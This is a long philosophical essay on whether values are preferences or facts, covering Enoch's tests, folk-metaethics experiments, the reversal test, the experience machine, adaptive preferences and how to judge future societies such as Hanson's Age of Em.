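One of Enoch's arguments starts with a joke he borrows from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it, and he wouldn't dislike it in the situation he imagines. But a woman makes sense when she says she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have falsely believed that the sun goes round the earth. A man also makes sense when he says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and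 slavery is wrong. Enoch concludes that morality is like astronomy rather than taste in food, because what is right or wrong doesn't depend on what we happen to believe or like.

Another test is to ask what would be true if people thought differently. Top hats are out of fashion, but they wouldn't be if everyone wore them and thought them smart. Smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women is like smoking in this respect, because if everyone approved of it, they would all be mistaken.

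The remaining test is how it feels to disagree or to make up one's mind. Someone who argues that dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate seems to be stating a preference, while someone who argues about whether human activity warms the planet seems to be after a truth that predates the argument. Enoch finds that arguing about abortion feels just like arguing about the climate. He finds the same when people decide alone, since a person choosing chocolate asks herself what she likes, but a person wondering whether abortion is wrong doesn't seem to be asking about herself.

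The first two tests distinguish opposition to slavery from a dislike of spinach, but they may not distinguish morality from preference in general. The child wants to avoid spinach only for as long as he dislikes it. Derek Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, but many desires aren't. A woman in Wales might want her grandchildren to speak Welsh, while knowing that she wouldn't have cared if she had grown up in London. She can still say, "I'm glad I grew up here, because otherwise I wouldn't have bothered to teach them, and they would have lost the language." Nobody would laugh at this, yet few people think it a stance-independent truth that those particular children should speak Welsh. Her preference applies even to situations in which she doesn't have it, and someone's opposition to slavery could work the same way.

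Enoch expects his opponents to try something like this. He notes that many philosophers who reject his view still care about passing the three tests and try to show how their theories can.

Whatever the tests show about realism, they can help us judge a future in which people's attitudes have changed. Suppose a woman dislikes the street cameras of 2070 and learns that people who grow up with them don't mind. She might say, "I'm glad I grew up before the cameras, because otherwise I wouldn't mind them, and they make me nervous." This has the same flaw as the spinach joke. If nervousness is her whole objection, it gives her no reason to worry about people who won't be nervous. But she might instead say, "I'm glad I grew up before the cameras, because otherwise I wouldn't notice how careful everyone has become about what they say." This objection makes sense even if people in 2070 are content.

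### What people say when someone disagrees with them

Enoch admits that he can't tell readers what moral disagreement feels like to them. He only predicts, "rather safely", that it feels the same to them as it does to him. Psychologists have tested something close to this prediction.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements of four kinds. Some were facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles) and some were ethical claims (it is morally bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday). Others concerned social conventions (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) or tastes (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, and marked it as true, false or an opinion.

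The experimenter then chose five statements on which the student had expressed a strong view, two of them ethical and one of each other kind. The experimenter told the student that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Students scored highest for objectivism on a statement if they had called it true or false and thought the other person mistaken, and lowest if they had called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken. Mixed answers scored in between.

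On average, the students treated ethical statements as clearly more objective than conventions and tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. These averages support Enoch, but the scores varied considerably across ethical statements and across students. The experimenter had picked only statements about which the student felt strongly, so indifference alone can't explain the variation. Some students must have held an ethical view firmly while treating it as less objective than a fact.

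Goodwin and Darley repeated the main finding in a second experiment with a better measure. They also asked people what they based their ethics on. As they had predicted, people who based their ethics on God, or on what it takes to be a good person, were more objectivist. To their surprise, so were people who based their ethics on the practical point that a society couldn't survive without such beliefs.

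Later studies found a similar average and more sources of variation. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as statements of physical fact, but younger participants treated them as less objective than older ones did. Beebe reports that, in a further study by Goodwin and Darley, people treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds, and moral claims as more objective when they believed most others accepted them. According to *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014), people's judgements of objectivity also depend on whether the person who disagrees is similar to them. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters disagree about whether an act is bad. The more open to new experience participants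 were, the more likely they were to answer that neither character had to be wrong.

In 2017, Jordan Theriault and colleagues compared morals, facts and preferences using ratings and brain scans, and got nearly the opposite of Goodwin and Darley's result. Participants rated moral claims as more like preferences than like facts. Moral claims and preferences also produced similar activity in a part of the brain that people use to think about other minds, while moral claims and facts did not. The scans are hard to interpret, though, because moral claims and preferences both make people wonder what others think. That alone could explain the similar activity, whether or not moral claims are a kind of preference.

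The way the question is asked matters. Pölzler and Wright collected ten ways in which earlier studies may have measured something other than a belief in objective moral truth. For example, a participant who says that neither side of a moral disagreement need be mistaken may only mean that nobody can know who is right. A participant who thinks that all moral claims are false had no suitable answer to choose. Pölzler and Wright therefore explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about morality, checked that participants had understood it, and asked the main question in several ways. In one task, participants chose what morality most resembles from options that included science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition and exclamations.

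Among the majority who denied that morality is objective, many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and those dominant in their culture. Even these people don't seem to treat morality quite like taste in ice cream, because people don't think that whether they like a flavour depends partly on their culture's beliefs. More recently, Moss et al. (2025) summarised earlier research as suggesting that people are pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. That would explain some of the conflict between studies, since the average would depend on which moral issues the researchers chose.

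None of these experiments could show whether realism is true, because they record how people react to a disagreement. People can treat a subject as factual when there are no facts in it, as believers in astrology do with the influence of the stars. Enoch accepts the same limit on his own three tests. He thinks religious talk passes all of them for many believers, which doesn't show that their religion is true. In his terms, a subject that passes the tests *aspires* to objectivity, but it may still not be objective. The experiments do weaken the claim that realism deserves the benefit of the doubt because morality seems objective to everyone. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) goes about as far, claiming that the findings are tentative evidence and put pressure on arguments for realism.

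### The argument from standing firm

Enoch has another argument, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), that doesn't depend on how anything feels. It starts from a moral principle, which is unusual in metaethics. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather see a film and the other would rather play tennis. They should take turns, toss a coin or find some other solution that favours neither. It would be wrong for one of them simply to insist. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality, and applies it to conflicts due to mere preferences.

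Sepielli's review of *Taking Morality Seriously* illustrates the contrast with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for its owner, and the other wants to torture it. Nobody recommends a coin toss here, and the first person should stand firm. Enoch argues that if moral judgements were mere preferences, this would be a conflict of preferences like the one about tennis, and she would have to compromise. She clearly doesn't have to, so he concludes that moral judgements aren't mere preferences.

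Enoch allows that Impartiality has exceptions, and says he has no account of exactly where it holds. He uses the argument against expressivism and against theories on which moral truth depends on our responses, but doesn't claim that it proves there are moral truths. In an interview, 3:AM's *shameless realism goes robust*, he makes the same contrast with flavours of ice cream, and admits that some opponents of his realism will say they can allow for standing firm too.

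In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* (2014), Manne and Sobel deny that the contrast lies where Enoch puts it, between conflicts of preference and moral conflicts. They begin with conflicts of preference in which nobody should compromise. If you own two watches and I have none and want both of yours, you don't owe me one. If you want Brussels sprouts for dinner and I would like you to eat dog food, you needn't mix in a little dog food. Enoch told them in discussion that the pressure to compromise arises when the two people have to act together. Manne and Sobel reply that the need to act together may then be producing the pressure, in which case the pressure would arise in moral conflicts too. They imagine two people who can save a child only if they agree on a method. Each thinks her own method is slightly better morally, though both are equally sure to work. If argument fails, the two should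 surely toss a coin.

Enoch could also say that the pressure exists in every conflict of preferences and that stronger considerations often hide it. But suppose I would like more stars in the sky and you like the sky as it is. Manne and Sobel find it hard to believe that either of us is under any pressure to become neutral about the stars.

Manne and Sobel mainly suggest that people may stand firm when getting their way is particularly important, whether or not the conflict is moral. Enoch's two examples differ in weight as well as in kind, since torture is a much graver matter than whether to see a film or play tennis. To separate these factors, Manne and Sobel look for moral conflicts with low stakes and conflicts of preference with high stakes. In one case, two friends have an afternoon for volunteering. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, and the other thinks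 it morally better to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. In another, Jack and Jill share their evening meals and agree that eating shrimp is morally fine, but Jack finds shrimp delicious and Jill finds it disgusting.

| | Little depends on who gets her way | A good deal depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of preferences | Film or tennis with a friend: compromise | Jill finds shrimp disgusting: she may refuse to eat it |
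| Moral conflict | Volunteering at the film society or the tennis club: compromise | One person thinks it acceptable to hurt dogs: the other stands firm |

The answers in this table differ between columns but not between rows. Jill's case is the most informative, because her preference is no stronger than Jack's. People's veto over what goes into their own bodies is much more important than their freedom to eat whatever they like. Manne and Sobel add that Jill's right to refuse shrimp would seem to them no stronger if her objection were moral. They mention sex as an even clearer example, in which the person who says no has precedence even if both people's preferences are equally strong.

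The suggestion works only if "important" means more than "important to me". A man who passionately wants to torture a dog could say that getting his way is very important to him. Manne and Sobel allow for a more impersonal kind of importance, and they concede that the crudest subjectivism, which has no such notion, may have a problem here. They think Enoch's argument doesn't help answer the basic question of whether expressivists and others can explain impersonal importance.

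Sepielli's simpler explanation is that the dog is a party to the conflict. Once its interests count, someone who insists on finding the owner is being impartial, because she is adding the dog's very strong interest to her own weak one. Enoch would answer that the torturer's wish is no reason to hurt the dog, whereas an impartial solution has to give that wish some weight. Sepielli thinks this confuses people with their wishes, since everyone can matter even if some of their wishes don't. Many philosophers think that a taste for other creatures' suffering deserves little or no weight.

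A realist can object that a subjectivist seems to favour herself if she uses her own attitudes to decide which tastes to discount. But favouring oneself normally means giving a wish more weight because it is one's own. A subjectivist who discounts all cruel wishes, including her own, isn't doing that. She is acting on her own values, but so is a realist who acts on his moral beliefs.

Enoch's argument does succeed against anyone who thinks that moral judgements are just like a preference for tennis. David Sobel, one of his two critics, doesn't think they are. *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) defends the view that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her and what she has reason to do. Sobel finds this most convincing for matters of taste, such as flannel pyjamas or chocolate ice cream, where it hardly makes sense to say that an option is better for someone who is indifferent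 to it. But he grants that attitudes are not a plausible basis for what is morally required, and that this is something a subjectivist needs to explain.

For the question of triviality, the shrimp is enough. Jill may refuse it without claiming that shrimp is objectively disgusting. Likewise, someone may refuse to accept a future on the strength of a preference, provided that enough depends on it. (How she should deal with people whose preferences point the other way is a harder matter.)

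### Could ice cream be objectively good?

The argument that values are trivial carries an unstated assumption that values would be important if they were facts. Don Loeb (2003) gives a reason to doubt this in *Gastronomic Realism*. He uses the standard arguments for moral realism to defend the view that some foods are really better than others, whatever anyone believes, and not just healthier, cheaper or more popular.

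Realists point out that morality seems to come from outside us and that we discuss it as though it were factual. Loeb replies that the same is true of food, since we experience a plate of pad Thai as good, wonder whether we have chosen the best dish, and call people philistines if they can't tell real maple syrup from the imitation. Realists blame some moral disagreement on ignorance or distraction, and Loeb can explain some disagreement about food the same way. His son thought haggis was excellent until he learned what was in it, then thought it was awful, perhaps because this irrelevant information distorted his judgement.

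Some realists also argue that moral facts explain events. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon suggested that a midshipman did little to rescue the Donner party, pioneers starving in the snow, because he was "just no damned good". Loeb says that, in the same way, the makers of Ben & Jerry's have never sold ketchup-and-onion ice cream because it would be awful. Gastronomic realists can also borrow the naturalists' answer to Mackie's argument from queerness. They can say that a hot dog's goodness is a natural property, and that a good hot dog is easier to recognise than a good person.

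Loeb, an opponent of moral realism, withholds judgement on whether the parallel refutes these arguments. He was tempted to conclude that it does, since arguments that support something as silly as gastronomic realism can't be much good, but the parallel might equally show that gastronomic realism is less silly than it looks. He also notes one possible difference, which is that moral demands seem to apply to people regardless of their preferences, while demands about food ordinarily don't. Many realists would call this difference crucial, since people have to refrain from murder but don't have to eat well.

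Loeb then supposes that gastronomic realism is true and that we have become good at telling which foods are better. He might improve his diet, but sooner or later he would meet an excellent food that still tastes awful to him, however often he tries it. Hardly anyone thinks he should go on eating it. He would know a fact about value and could sensibly ignore it in favour of what he likes. Loeb thinks something similar may be true of moral facts, in which case it would matter less than people suppose whether there are any.

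The comparison with morality seems weaker here, because a diner who ignores the excellence of a dish deprives only himself, whereas someone who ignores moral value usually harms someone else. But the example does show that being a fact doesn't make a value weighty. There is a fact about how many spoons are in the drawer, but it is trivial. If the superiority of pistachio were also a fact, it still wouldn't be worth arguing about. Learning whether a value is stance-independent therefore wouldn't tell an assessor how much weight to give it.

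### What makes a preference weighty

An assessor needs some other way to tell which preferences deserve weight. There are at least five things to look at.

*Stakes* are what happens to anyone if the preference is outweighed. *Concern for others* is whether the preference is about other people's lives and held for their sake. *Stability under reflection* is whether the holder would still have the preference if she knew more and thought harder. The *difficulty of giving it up* includes how much else in her life and outlook would have to change. The last consideration is whether she *wants to keep* the preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt emphasized this in 1971, with the example of a drug addict who craves his drug and wishes that he didn't.

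A woman might prefer brick and stone buildings to glass towers, and also want nobody to be a slave. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that no stance-independent fact makes either preference correct.

| | Brick and stone rather than glass | Nobody should be a slave |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | She walks past buildings that she finds ugly. | People live and die as someone else's property. |
| Concern for others | Slight. It is mostly about what she sees from the pavement. | Almost complete. She has never been in danger of slavery herself. |
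| Stability under reflection | Doubtful. A good book on modern architecture might change her mind. | High. The more she reads of what slaves wrote about their lives, the firmer the wish becomes. |
| Cost of giving it up | She loses some of her pleasure in old streets. | She has to rethink nearly everything she believes about how to treat people. |
| Wanting to keep it | If the city fills with glass, she would gladly learn to like it. | She would be horrified to learn to like slavery. |

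The two preferences differ most in the last row. If someone offered her a pill that made her enjoy glass towers, she might well take it, since it would remove the problem. A pill that made her indifferent to slavery would not solve the problem, because people would still be enslaved. This is close to the spinach test, but here it measures how a person relates to her own preference and doesn't imply anything about moral facts.

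It makes more sense to call a preference trivial in a particular choice than to call it trivial in general. If the government plans to demolish the old town, a taste in architecture affects thousands of residents and generations of their descendants, and it may be the only reason not to go ahead. An architect who has built in brick all her life would also lose much more than most people by giving it up.

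A preference can also rank high on some of the five points and low on others. Sobel discusses a character, originally from John Rawls, who wants above all to count blades of grass. He has thought it over carefully, it would break his heart to stop, and he wouldn't wish to be cured. His preference is very weighty *to him*, which is a good reason to let him keep counting, but it doesn't give anyone else much reason to shape the future around it.

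A more disturbing case is the slave owner who wants to keep his slaves. The stakes are enormous, his wish may survive any amount of reflection, and he would lose his fortune and his view of himself if he gave it up. His wish meets four of the five points, failing only on concern for others, so the points are no use as a score. They show that a preference is serious, in that nobody should expect its holder to give it up as easily as a preference for an ice cream flavour, but not that it ought to win. A person who opposes him has to rely on what slavery does to the slaves, and perhaps on Sepielli's thought that some wishes deserve no weight, however strongly people hold them.

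Where a preference came from isn't one of the five. An accidental history may be a reason to check a value for mistakes, but it is little evidence of how much the value matters. A woman would have loved other children if she had met someone else at a party, and nobody thinks this makes her love for her own children trivial. So Scott Alexander isn't necessarily just being stubborn when he defends values that he himself calls provincial and arbitrary.

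Most of the preferences that divide people about the future, such as the dislike of being watched, lie somewhere between the taste for brick and the hatred of slavery. The stakes of that dislike depend partly on facts, such as whether the officials of 2070 are honest. It involves little concern for others in a person who merely feels awkward on camera, but a great deal in someone who is thinking of journalists' sources and of wives hiding from violent husbands. Its stability is hard to judge because people get used to cameras, which isn't the same as reflecting on them. A man's objection has failed under reflection if he drops it because he has learned that nobody misuses the recordings, but not if he has simply stopped noticing the cameras.

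A man who would happily take a pill that stopped him minding surveillance cameras has only a discomfort, and it might be easier for everyone if he took it. His neighbour would refuse the pill because, if everyone took it, nobody would be left to complain when an official started blackmailing people. Her dislike of being watched is a value, and an assessor who recorded both of them as "uncomfortable with surveillance" would miss the more important objection.

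## Checking a verdict for error

Tom, a retired bus driver, thinks the society of 2070 would be dreadful because hardly anyone in it has a job. His verdict could be mistaken even if it is only a preference. He may be imagining families queuing for soup, although the description says everyone has an income that covers housing, food and medical care. He may dislike a life without work mainly because he has never known anyone who lived that way and wasn't poor. Or he may be relying on a standard, that people should earn what they eat, which he would drop if someone reminded him that his grandchildren don't earn their food.

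These are mistakes on any metaethical view, because Tom would be wrong about the society he is judging or about what he cares about.

### What would he want if he knew more?

A person's *idealised preferences* are what she would favour if she were fully informed, which includes knowing what each option would really be like. They can differ from her actual preferences, as they do for Railton's dehydrated traveller Lonnie. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two more examples: a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, and someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

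Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that preferences *make* things good should care more about informed preferences. People replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, replacing the battery would be pointless. Improving a preference seems equally pointless unless there is an independent fact about value for it to match.

Sobel answers by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleans her palate between samples, and the testers make sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the first one. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream itself, and they don't assume that one flavour is objectively best. Similarly, if Tom is picturing soup queues, he is responding to a different society from the one in the description.

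This is a good reason to correct Tom's false beliefs, but full information involves more than that. The order in which people learn facts can affect what they come to want. Suppose a woman with no settled view about street cameras spends a month reading the files of the East German secret police, and then meets parents whose child's killer was caught on camera. She might come to oppose the cameras. If she had met the parents first, she might have read the files as a warning about one bad government and come to support the cameras. She would know the same facts either way. If her view depends on the order in which she considers them, there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed. To choose the order that leads to better values, she would already have to know which values were better.

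*On the limits of idealized values* treats the theory sympathetically, but lists indeterminacy and circularity among its problems and expresses doubt that it can supply an authoritative standard of value. Another problem, which the paper calls passivity, is roughly that a person can't leave it to a hypothetical, wiser self to decide what she values, and at some point has to decide for herself.

An assessor can still use idealised preferences to check a verdict for error. If Tom would give up his verdict on every route of idealisation anyone can think of, he should drop it. If he would keep it on all of them, he has good reason to keep it. If the result depends on the route, as it does for the woman's view of the cameras, more information won't settle it.

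### The reversal test

People often prefer things as they are just because they are used to them being that way. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when the preference is irrational, and cite a study in which researchers offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some of the second group may have owned generators, and Bostrom and Ord admit that single studies usually allow such alternative explanations. They rely instead on the many studies that point the same way.

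Their test for this bias applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees:

1. Take a change that someone thinks would be bad, such as an increase in human intelligence.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

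Average human intelligence could have been at many different levels, and at most of them a small change in one direction or the other would be an improvement. It would be a surprising coincidence if humanity were at one of the few levels where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body that had expressed many doubts about extending the human life span. The Council briefly wondered whether lives had already become too long. It then said that it wouldn't shorten them, but that it didn't consider the present life span ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the Council should explain why.

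Such arguments sometimes exist. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, and making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Critics who would welcome the opposite change don't need such an argument. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents already control too much about their children, so he seems to pass the test. So does anyone who objects to the cameras of 2070 and would like fewer cameras now.

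Costs and risks are hard to weigh without letting the same bias back in, so Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test*. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want the authorities to add more poison to prevent this. But leaving the water alone results in enhanced intelligence, so people who would do that apparently don't think enhancement is bad on balance, even after taking account of the costs of adjusting and the risk of surprises.

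The test is less useful for transformative technology than for a modest reform. Bostrom and Ord note that it gives a less definite result when the proposed change is very large, because a large change spans a wide range of levels, which is more likely to include the best one. The future described in The Age of Em would also change wages, bodies, families and death at once, and it is unclear what the opposite would be.

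The reversal test also can't distinguish a bias from a considered wish to keep what exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have some reason to preserve a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. A person who feels this way, as she might about a cathedral, a language or the human species, would resist change in either direction, so the test would make her look biased. Bostrom and Ord ask only which consequences are better, so they haven't shown that she is wrong to give existing things special weight.

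### Would you leave the experience machine?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, without their knowing they were in it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 out of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality to the machine when asked Nozick's question. Many philosophers have concluded from such reactions that more matters in a life than how it feels.

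Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mostly attached to the life they already had, so in a 2010 paper he reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 students, who read different versions of the story.

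| What the student learned about real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| You are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared only about pleasure, nearly all would have left for Monaco, yet half stayed. Many of those who stayed would presumably have refused to enter Nozick's machine. In another version, which stressed that real life was nothing like the life participants knew, 59 per cent stayed.

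The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports only the 13 per cent and contrasts it with the large majority who refuse to enter the machine. This makes the effect look bigger than it is, since a person can value reality and still not want to spend it in prison. The 13 per cent is also just three students out of 24. Weijers notes that De Brigard never put Nozick's original question to his students, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the different question and how much from the different people.

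Basil Smith, another critic, noticed that Nozick's machine can supply love, whereas De Brigard's students would have had to give up everyone they thought they knew. A student who chose to stay for her friends' sake may have been loyal rather than biased. Weijers accepts that this difference may have exaggerated the effect but still thinks some status quo bias remains.

Weijers then tried to remove the distortions one at a time. A third of the students who refused Nozick's machine had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. When Weijers reworded the story to prevent such mistakes, the share choosing the machine rose by 16 percentage points. It rose by another 12 when students chose for a stranger, and by another 12, to 55 per cent, when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. Weijers concludes that a fair version of the story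 gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters.

When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone could therefore accept the pill and refuse the machine because she values contact with reality, not merely because the pill seems less alien. The drug that Ruth and Dan disagreed about is like the pill in this respect, since its users still know that their jobs are dull.

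In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and observes that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning there. But these users know that it is virtual and can log off.

These experiments can all show that a preference depends on where a person starts. Someone who recoils from a largely virtual future can usefully ask whether she would leave it if she had grown up there. If she would stay, it doesn't follow that reality is worthless. She may have learned that her preference came from familiarity, or that she would have loved the people she grew up with.

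### How much will you change?

Tom also says that *he* would be miserable in 2070. This is a forecast, and by then he would have had decades to get used to the changes. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people are poor at such forecasts because they underestimate how much they will change.

More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years or predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. In a smaller study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert now by the band that was their favourite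 ten years ago.

The comparison is between different people, and it relies on memory. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked for this using an American study that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to those that people in their own study remembered, and larger than those that people predicted. This supports the memories of personality change, but it doesn't show that memories of past *values* are accurate.

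The gap between predicted and actual change could also arise statistically, even if people know how changeable they are. Suppose that everyone's score for some trait will move by two points in ten years, and is equally likely to move up or down. Each person's best prediction is her present score, so everyone will predict no change and be wrong by two points. Similarly, if each person has a 40 per cent chance of changing her favourite food, the best guess for all of them is that it will stay the same, and two-fifths of them will be wrong. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who knew that she might go off a band should offer less for a distant ticket, but that study had only 170 participants.

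It is unclear how large the illusion is, or whether it is an illusion at all. The practical advice applies either way, because even the best possible guess about one's future tastes shouldn't be treated as certain. Tom should be less sure that he would be miserable in 2070, though he can still think it would be a pity if he changed so much that he didn't mind living then.

### Seeing the future as its residents would

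Hanson, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, advises readers to look at the Age of Em through its residents' eyes, to see what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to what they would say against *our* era. An em might ask how anyone tolerated a world in which one fall from a ladder could permanently destroy a mind. The exercise is a useful corrective because outsiders tend to notice what a strange society lacks and overlook what its members would miss in ours.

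But residents can also be wrong about their own lives, partly because people adjust their wishes to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster calls such preferences *adaptive* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice himself adjusting, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of adjusted expectations from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

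Employers in Hanson's scenario choose whom to copy, and Alexander notes in his review that they can ignore the moral horror of 99 per cent of people by copying the 1 per cent who don't mind. An em chosen this way who loves her job is like a fox who never cared for grapes. Her contentment is real, so anyone who objects to her society has to object to something else, such as how few kinds of people it contains.

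Employers could also alter the workers, and one arrangement Alexander describes doesn't require a drug. An em spends every day on holiday. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of almost unbroken holiday and would sincerely say so in a survey, although about 99.9 per cent of the company's ems are at work at any moment. The average answer would therefore give a false picture of how the ems spend their time.

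One way to sort these cases is to ask what the residents would choose if they had more options. The fox would probably eat the grapes if he had a ladder, and the natural workaholic would return to work within days if she were given a month off. The altered worker is harder to classify because his answer may depend on whether he is still taking the drug when someone asks him. When medication lifts someone's depression, most of his friends think he sees his life more accurately than before, so people don't always follow the natural inclination to trust the undrugged person. Deciding which version of the worker to believe requires a view about what the drug does to him, and that view is partly a value judgement.

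The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper limit in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her main real example is having a first child. She also imagines that you could become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that a human can't understand what it is like. Their testimony is of limited help, since becoming vampires may have given them the preferences that make them enjoy it.

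Becoming an em, or growing up among copies of oneself, would presumably be transformative in this sense. An outsider can learn from Hanson's exercise how ems spend their days and what they complain about, but perhaps not what it is like to be one of a thousand copies. The problem also affects idealised preferences. A fully informed judge would have to know what it is like to live as an em and as a human who has never been one, and whichever she experienced first would affect how she experienced the other. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but it is riskier for a whole society, especially if the change cannot be reversed.

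### Our horrified ancestors

A common reply to people horrified by the Age of Em is that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, with our secular governments, divorces and working mothers. Since their horror doesn't prove that our society is bad, the argument goes, our horror at the future doesn't prove that it will be bad.

This is right as far as it goes. Horror is evidence against a future only if people feel it more often about bad changes than about good ones, and their record of telling the two apart isn't impressive. But the argument gives no reason to think that the future will be *good*. Alexander grants that our ancestors would be appalled by us, but he criticizes people who infer that they should approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value. He recalls a story set in a typical science-fiction future of starships and plenty, except that rape was legal and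 people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the writer for imagining it. Alexander thinks that people who say they accept any future values have in mind only values slightly more progressive than their own. If they really accepted any future values, they would have to accept those in the story.

A common version of the ancestor argument appeals to our gratitude that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about Hanson's criticism of people who fear AI, replies that this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with the process that gave them theirs. Carlsmith would instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't stopped us. Aristotle defended slavery,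 but perhaps he could have come to see that nobody is by nature another person's property. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he thinks values have changed mostly through competition, accident and economic growth rather than better reasoning. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson is exaggerating, but notes that if values keep drifting this way, we should expect our descendants to horrify us too, even after we reflect, and it is hard to see why that should reassure us.

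The ancestor argument is more useful when applied to one objection at a time. Many of our ancestors opposed votes for women because they falsely believed that women couldn't reason about politics. Anyone whose horror at the future rests on a similar belief should look for evidence. Other objections might still hold. A farmer from 1750 might be appalled by a shed holding thirty thousand chickens, and plenty of people today would agree with him. Tom can ask which kind of objection he has. If he thinks people without jobs always take to drink, he can look at what happens to people who inherit money. But if his objection is that a good life includes being needed, his great-grandparents' mistakes give him no reason to drop it.

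### Fixing the values of the next generation

People who are sure of their verdict may want to shape their descendants' values, not just warn them. C. S. Lewis, the writer and Christian apologist, worried about this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation, perhaps in the hundredth century, that learns to shape human nature completely. A few hundred "conditioners" in that generation would decide what everyone after them would value. Later people might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have settled how they used them.

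Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he thought separated teaching from manipulation. He compared a father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, and believes it himself, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to, he is more like a poultry-keeper. Without an objective law, Lewis thought, anyone who shapes other people's values is manipulating them, and the conditioners are tyrants.

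Carlsmith takes the worry seriously because he thinks advanced AI could put some people in roughly the conditioners' position, and because anyone who trains an AI to have particular values is already doing something like conditioning. But he rejects Lewis's conclusion. Even if everyone is a tyrant unless morality is objective, that doesn't show that morality is objective. It also matters whose values one is changing. Breaking into a woman's house and rewiring her brain is tyranny, but causing a person with kind values to exist, instead of a different person with cruel ones, overrides nobody's wishes. The person created this way still deliberates and chooses, as people do whose values came from chance, so he isn't a slave merely because somebody foresaw his choices.

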